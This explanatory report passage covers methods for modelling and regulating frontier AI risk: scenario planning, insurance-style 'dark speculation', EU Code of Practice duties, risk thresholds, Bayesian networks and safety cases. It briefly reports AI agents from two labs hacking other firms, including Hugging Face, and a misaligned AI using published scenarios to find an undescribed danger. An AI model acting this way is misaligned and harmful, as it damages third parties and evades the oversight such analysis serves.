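Monitoring first is close to the best choice in the first two futures but fails badly in the third, so the government should ask whether the risk could become high without any warning. In the second future the two safeguard policies cost almost the same, so the choice between them depends on the other two futures. Monitoring first is cheaper on average only if high risk without a warning is less than about a tenth as likely as low risk. Experts may find that comparison easier than estimating the risk. Looking for better warning signs might also improve the policy of monitoring first.

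Lempert and colleagues illustrate the last step with a 2002 climate study, which calculated how likely severe climate damage and large climate swings would have to be before a government should abandon a particular flexible strategy. The choice depended on those two probabilities and hardly at all on the study's other uncertainties.

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to look for weaknesses in water management in the Colorado River Basin, and Costa Rica used it to evaluate its climate commitments.

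The method still relies on judgement. Analysts choose the model, the range of each assumption and the policies, and the "robust" policy may fail in a future they neglected. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this, and think predict-then-act is probably more useful where scientists can set firm limits on a problem or there are few ways to hedge. AI risk analysts have no model comparable to those used for river basins. They can vary the structure of a model as well as its numbers, but the computer can only test structures that somebody has thought of.

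### Scenarios without probabilities

Planners can also test policies against a handful of written scenarios, without the computer model. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this for AI. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

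Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG's researchers discarded the combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, checking pairs and triplets of answers instead of reading every combination. They grouped the rest into about ten types. The published version, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios, each with two endings, and no probabilities.

In the "Plateau" scenario, AI progress slows because developers run out of good data. In one ending, cheap open models spread and people adapt to them gradually. In the other, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open model in December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments.

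An official could use the pair to test a ban on releasing powerful open models. The ban would prevent much of the damage in the second ending but could reduce the benefits in the first. Better cyber defences would help in both, although they might be poor value in the first. Without probabilities, the official can see the trade-off but can't say how much to spend on each policy.

Choosing which scenarios to include also involves judgements of likelihood, because discarding one as implausible treats its probability as close to zero. CFG's researchers left out the case of powerful open models without large-scale misuse because they thought the misuse scenarios mattered more for policy, though they didn't consider the omitted case unlikely. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but a reader who judges the danger by counting bad endings will get a distorted idea of it.

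Events can make a scenario less likely even if nobody gave it a probability. In "Plateau", progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic that November showed progress speeding up. A planner who had assigned probabilities would now lower the one for this scenario, while a planner without them can only keep the scenario unchanged or drop it, even though a plateau could still come later.

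### Dark Speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent proposal for combining imaginative scenarios with numbers. It starts from the problem that nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows", and aims to move events from the third group to the second before they happen.

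They take their model from terrorism insurance. The US government sends insurers a detailed story about an invented attack, such as a bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay. The story specifies the street corner, the date and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar process for AI:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe.
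2. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, independently judge how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures into an estimate of the total known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures, and then starts again with a new story.

Decision-makers receive the frequency and the cost separately, so they can apply their own thresholds.

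The mathematics treats catastrophes as random events with a frequency λ and an average cost ξ, so each type adds λ × ξ to the expected yearly loss. Suppose the writers think of two catastrophes. One has a yearly frequency of 0.001 and a cost of $10 billion, and the other a frequency of 0.0002 and a cost of $100 billion. They add $10 million and $20 million a year. Analysts who don't write such stories might still think of each catastrophe, with probability π. On average they miss

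(1 − π) × λ × ξ

of the expected loss from each. If π is 0.3, they miss $21 million of the $30 million.

They also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year. If the cost of each catastrophe is fixed, the variance of the yearly loss is the sum of λ × ξ². The standard deviation here is about $1.4 billion, nearly 50 times the average yearly loss. SaferAI's simulation leaves out this year-to-year variation.

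The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about costs average out to zero, so it does not prove that speculation improves estimates. If they overestimated every imagined catastrophe tenfold, ignoring the stories could give a more accurate total. This danger is the main reason Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters. Writers need to make a catastrophe vivid and complete, which may convince them that it is likely. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can say that it would almost never happen. If the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, one exaggerated estimate could push the total high enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology, especially in the early rounds.

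Separating the roles probably helps, but the underwriters still read the story, and the analysts who overrated the Polish invasion scenario hadn't written it either. The precedent also covers only half of the task. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, which they can work out from their policies once the bomb and its location are specified. For AI, they would also need to estimate how often anyone will use it for an unprecedented attack, which experts already dispute.

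Detail also makes a story's probability hard to estimate. The chance of an attack on exactly that corner on exactly that day is practically zero, so an underwriter has to treat the story as an example of a wider class. If one underwriter estimates the chance of any such bomb in Atlanta and another the chance of one in any American city, their answers aren't comparable. If the next story is set in Chicago, adding its risk to the total may count the same danger twice. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details are sufficient for an estimate but don't settle the question.

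They also list other limits. Their basic model assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, but one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks. Scenario writers may favor dramatic events or events in fields they know. The process also leaves out slow changes by design, so it would miss a gradual loss of control.

Publishing the stories may also be risky. Criminals could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system could use them to see which dangers people expect and choose one that nobody has described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, but fewer people could then check those stories for mistakes. Carpenter and colleagues present no trial of the whole process, and argue that running it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

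## Use in company policy and law

Companies that build the most advanced AI models now have a legal reason to write risk scenarios. The European Union's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, released a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

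### What signatories of the EU Code must do

The part of the Code on risk, which anyone can read in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy, names four risks that every signatory must consider. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for others. Before putting a model on the market, they go through four steps for each risk:

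1. Write risk scenarios. The company decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be.
2. Model the risk, starting from the scenarios and using methods that are at least "state of the art" (Measure 3.3).
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Compare the result with the company's own criteria for acceptable risk, allowing a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

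The steps are in the same order as in SaferAI's method, but the third doesn't require numbers. A company may give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. It may instead write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or just "moderate", which nobody could later show to be wrong.

The second step is less strict than it looks, because the Code doesn't specify a method. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever the companies themselves accept as best. In their September 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues cite a working paper from Oxford and write that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. One company could therefore run a Monte Carlo simulation and another fill in a colour-coded grid, and both could claim to comply. Companies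 must still record why they chose a method and show that record to the Commission's AI Office on request.

Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Reasons could include new capabilities, a serious incident or near miss, or evidence that the tests were misleading. For its most capable models, a company must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, is about as safe as one already assessed, or will have a more capable successor within a month. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop preferred a similar combination of triggers and deadlines.

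### What governments can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the legal site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company just for refusing a request for information. These penalties are for breaking the Act, so a company that hasn't signed the Code must still show that it assesses and reduces systemic risks.

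The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test in October, when the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, including Hugging Face (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Whatever the legal outcome, the Code gives this kind of incident as an example of a reason to update a model's report.

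The American state laws are less specific about method. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they deal with them. Jackson and colleagues summarise the catastrophic risks as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical safety incidents.

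California's definition sets the size of the harm but not the probability above which the risk is unacceptable. A risk threshold needs both, because almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to $1 billion in damage.

### Limits on capability and limits on harm

Companies mostly base their own limits on what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026, compared the cyber thresholds in their safety frameworks at the time. OpenAI's "high" level included a model that could automate an entire cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. One of Microsoft's thresholds was "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill. Few thresholds were numerical, but Magic, a smaller developer, used a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft had included a doubling of attackers' productivity, but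 the company later dropped that threshold.

When a company defines a risk threshold with words such as "meaningful", the company itself decides whether it has crossed that threshold. The baseline can also move, because many frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available. If each of five successive models adds 20% to the risk, a company could call every increase modest while the risk grows to about two and a half times its original level.

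A limit on harm, such as a rule that a model must not add more than $100 million a year to the expected damage from ransomware, would avoid both problems. Such a limit also takes safeguards into account, because restricting access to a model lowers the damage it can add. But nobody can measure the added damage before release, whereas a company can test a capability in days. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore recommended a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would first decide how much risk is too much, use that to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mostly on the capability limits in day-to-day decisions.

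The March 2025 pilot illustrates this conversion. Suppose a company decides that its model must not double the expected harm in the pilot's scenario. With everything else fixed, the harm doubles when the chance of completing the step rises from 25% to 50%. On the average curve, this happens when the hardest task the model can solve took the fastest human team about 260 minutes. On group A's curve, it happens at about 190 minutes. Group B's estimates never exceeded 38%, so by those estimates a model could solve every task in the pilot and stay within the limit. The difficulty is that the capability threshold depends on which experts' estimates the company accepts.

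The Code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. Estimates of harm are optional.

### Why AI has no one-in-a-billion rule

Nuclear power and aviation have numerical limits on risk. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than one instance of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years would have met this benchmark, but the pessimistic end of its range, one in 4,000, would not have.

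For large aircraft, the chance of each failure that would cause a catastrophe must be below one in a billion per flight hour. European certification guidance explains how regulators derived this limit. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to failures of the aircraft's systems, or one in 10 million flight hours. The regulators assumed for convenience that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided this rate equally among them.

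Nobody can repeat this calculation for AI, because AI has no long accident record to start from and no list of 100 ways to fail. It also has no unit like the flight hour, since an hour of a student using a model to revise for an exam doesn't carry a risk comparable to an hour of criminals using it to plan an extortion.

Even with better data, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* treats this as a question for society that can't be answered with statistics. The people who would suffer from an AI-enabled attack mostly have no say in whether a company releases the model, and public pressure may take years to change the rules. Nuclear regulation also changed slowly. The NRC adopted its first numerical safety goals in 1986, eleven years after WASH-1400.

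### One harm per what?

A limit also means little until it specifies the event. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the probability could refer to a single interaction with an AI system or to any interaction in a year. Suppose each interaction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm, and people have a billion interactions with the system each year. If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in the year is

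1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

A company could truthfully report either figure, but the first makes the risk sound as low as an airliner's, while the second means serious harm is more likely than not.

The independence assumption matters here as well. If harmful interactions came in bursts of ten, for instance because one malicious user repeated whatever worked, the average would still be one a year, but the chance of any harm in a given year would fall to about 10%, and the years with harm would be worse.

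Gasiola and colleagues call deliberately choosing a flattering definition "risk hacking", and recommend requiring estimates under several definitions. A company might also collect little data, find no harm in it and report a probability of zero. Even if a company checks a million random interactions and finds no harm, by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be three in a million, which is 3,000 harmful interactions in a billion. Gasiola and colleagues are mainly concerned with the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the Act's definition of risk also covers general-purpose models. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

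A limit on yearly damage must also specify how sure the company has to be that damage will stay below it. SaferAI's AI-generated estimate for ransomware against small firms had a most likely value of $103 million and a 95th percentile of $1.75 billion. A company with this estimate would easily meet a $500 million limit if judged by the first figure, but would far exceed it if judged by the second. Regulators who want assurance of safety would have to use the high end, which a company could bring under the limit by reducing either the risk or the uncertainty.

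### A network that tracks a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using Bayesian networks to replace yes-or-no capability limits with probabilities. SaferAI's networks each follow one kind of attack from start to finish. The proposed network would instead represent the wider situation, including AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences. Its final variable would be the level of risk, with states such as "low" and "intolerable". The paper uses phishing as an illustration and doesn't set a threshold.

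A very small invented network shows the idea. Suppose a regulator considers it intolerable if phishing losses double within a year, and will act if the probability of that exceeds 10%. Experts estimate the probability under four conditions:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI capability | 2% | 1% |
| High AI capability | 20% | 5% |

The regulator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that AI capability is high and, separately, a 60% chance that defences are strong, which gives a 4.3% overall probability of intolerable losses. When tests show that capability is high, this probability rises to 11% and crosses the threshold. If companies respond by improving their email security, raising the chance of strong defences to 80%, the probability falls back to 8%. Better email security would not have affected whether a capability threshold was crossed.

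The regulator can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If losses doubled and the regulator had no test results, the probability that AI capability was high would rise from 30% to 77%.

Real networks would need far more variables, and the paper acknowledges that there may be too little data to fill them in. Some of the available data comes from security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell protection. Someone would have to keep revising the network's structure as well as its probabilities. The experts in the ransomware study disagreed so much about quantities that a regulator could get a result above or below a 10% threshold, depending on which experts it asked.

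### Risk models and safety cases

Some companies and researchers prefer to justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument has a main claim, such as "criminals cannot use this model to cause major damage", supported by narrower claims and the evidence for each. The narrower claims might be that the model fails at the hardest steps of an attack, that its safeguards block most harmful requests, and that the company would notice and stop persistent misuse.

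Risk modelers start from the ways harm could happen and calculate how much to expect, and they may find that an AI system is too dangerous to release. Safety case writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for support, so an outside critic is particularly important. Jackson and colleagues add that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk or to estimate how likely harm is. They see the two methods as complementary, with risk models supplying evidence for safety cases.

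Estimating the probability of each claim in a safety case can expose weaknesses that are easy to miss in a persuasive argument. If a safety case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Analysts can then use a risk model to estimate how much harm would result if one of them were false. The safety case would still hold if the safeguards failed but the AI model could do little that criminals can't already do. But if a failure would triple the expected harm, the company should put most of its effort into testing the safeguards.

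Signatories of the Code have to produce something close to a safety case. Their report on each model must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk is an example of how a company might argue this. It goes through several ways in which a misaligned model's actions could contribute to a catastrophe, argues against each, and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. The conclusion is in words, so a regulator couldn't compare it with a numerical limit.

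### Who should build, check and see the models

AI companies know the most about their own systems but have the strongest interest in a low risk estimate. Some participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues wanted developers to build at least a basic risk model at their own expense, and wanted outside evaluators to be free to challenge or extend it using independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer's model. Jackson and colleagues suggest research on assigning auditors at random, which would prevent companies from choosing a lenient one. Several of the paper's authors build risk models themselves and would benefit from more demand for such work, but the case for separating builders from auditors doesn't depend on who makes it.

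There was also support for a body like the IPCC, which would compare independently built models and publish an overall assessment. Participants worried that it would come under pressure to report low risks, since AI companies and their governments have a lot to gain from reassuring results.

It is less clear how much of a model to publish, because a detailed model of an attack could help attackers. Participants favoured several levels of disclosure, with the main findings public and the detailed scenarios and numbers shared only with trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact values, and less sensitive. But errors are often in the values, such as the disputed percentage behind SaferAI's count of ransomware groups. At least one independent reviewer therefore needs to see any such figures that are withheld from the public.

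Companies may also keep quiet about dangers they find because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants proposed legal protection for those who report a scenario in good faith before anyone has a remedy. They also suggested creating a neutral organisation to collect such reports, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which encourages people to report safety problems they might not want to take to the regulator.

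Under the Code, the AI Office receives each report on a model, including the risk modelling results, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office is therefore the only outside body certain to see how a signatory reached its estimates. In a statement released with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of this chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI.
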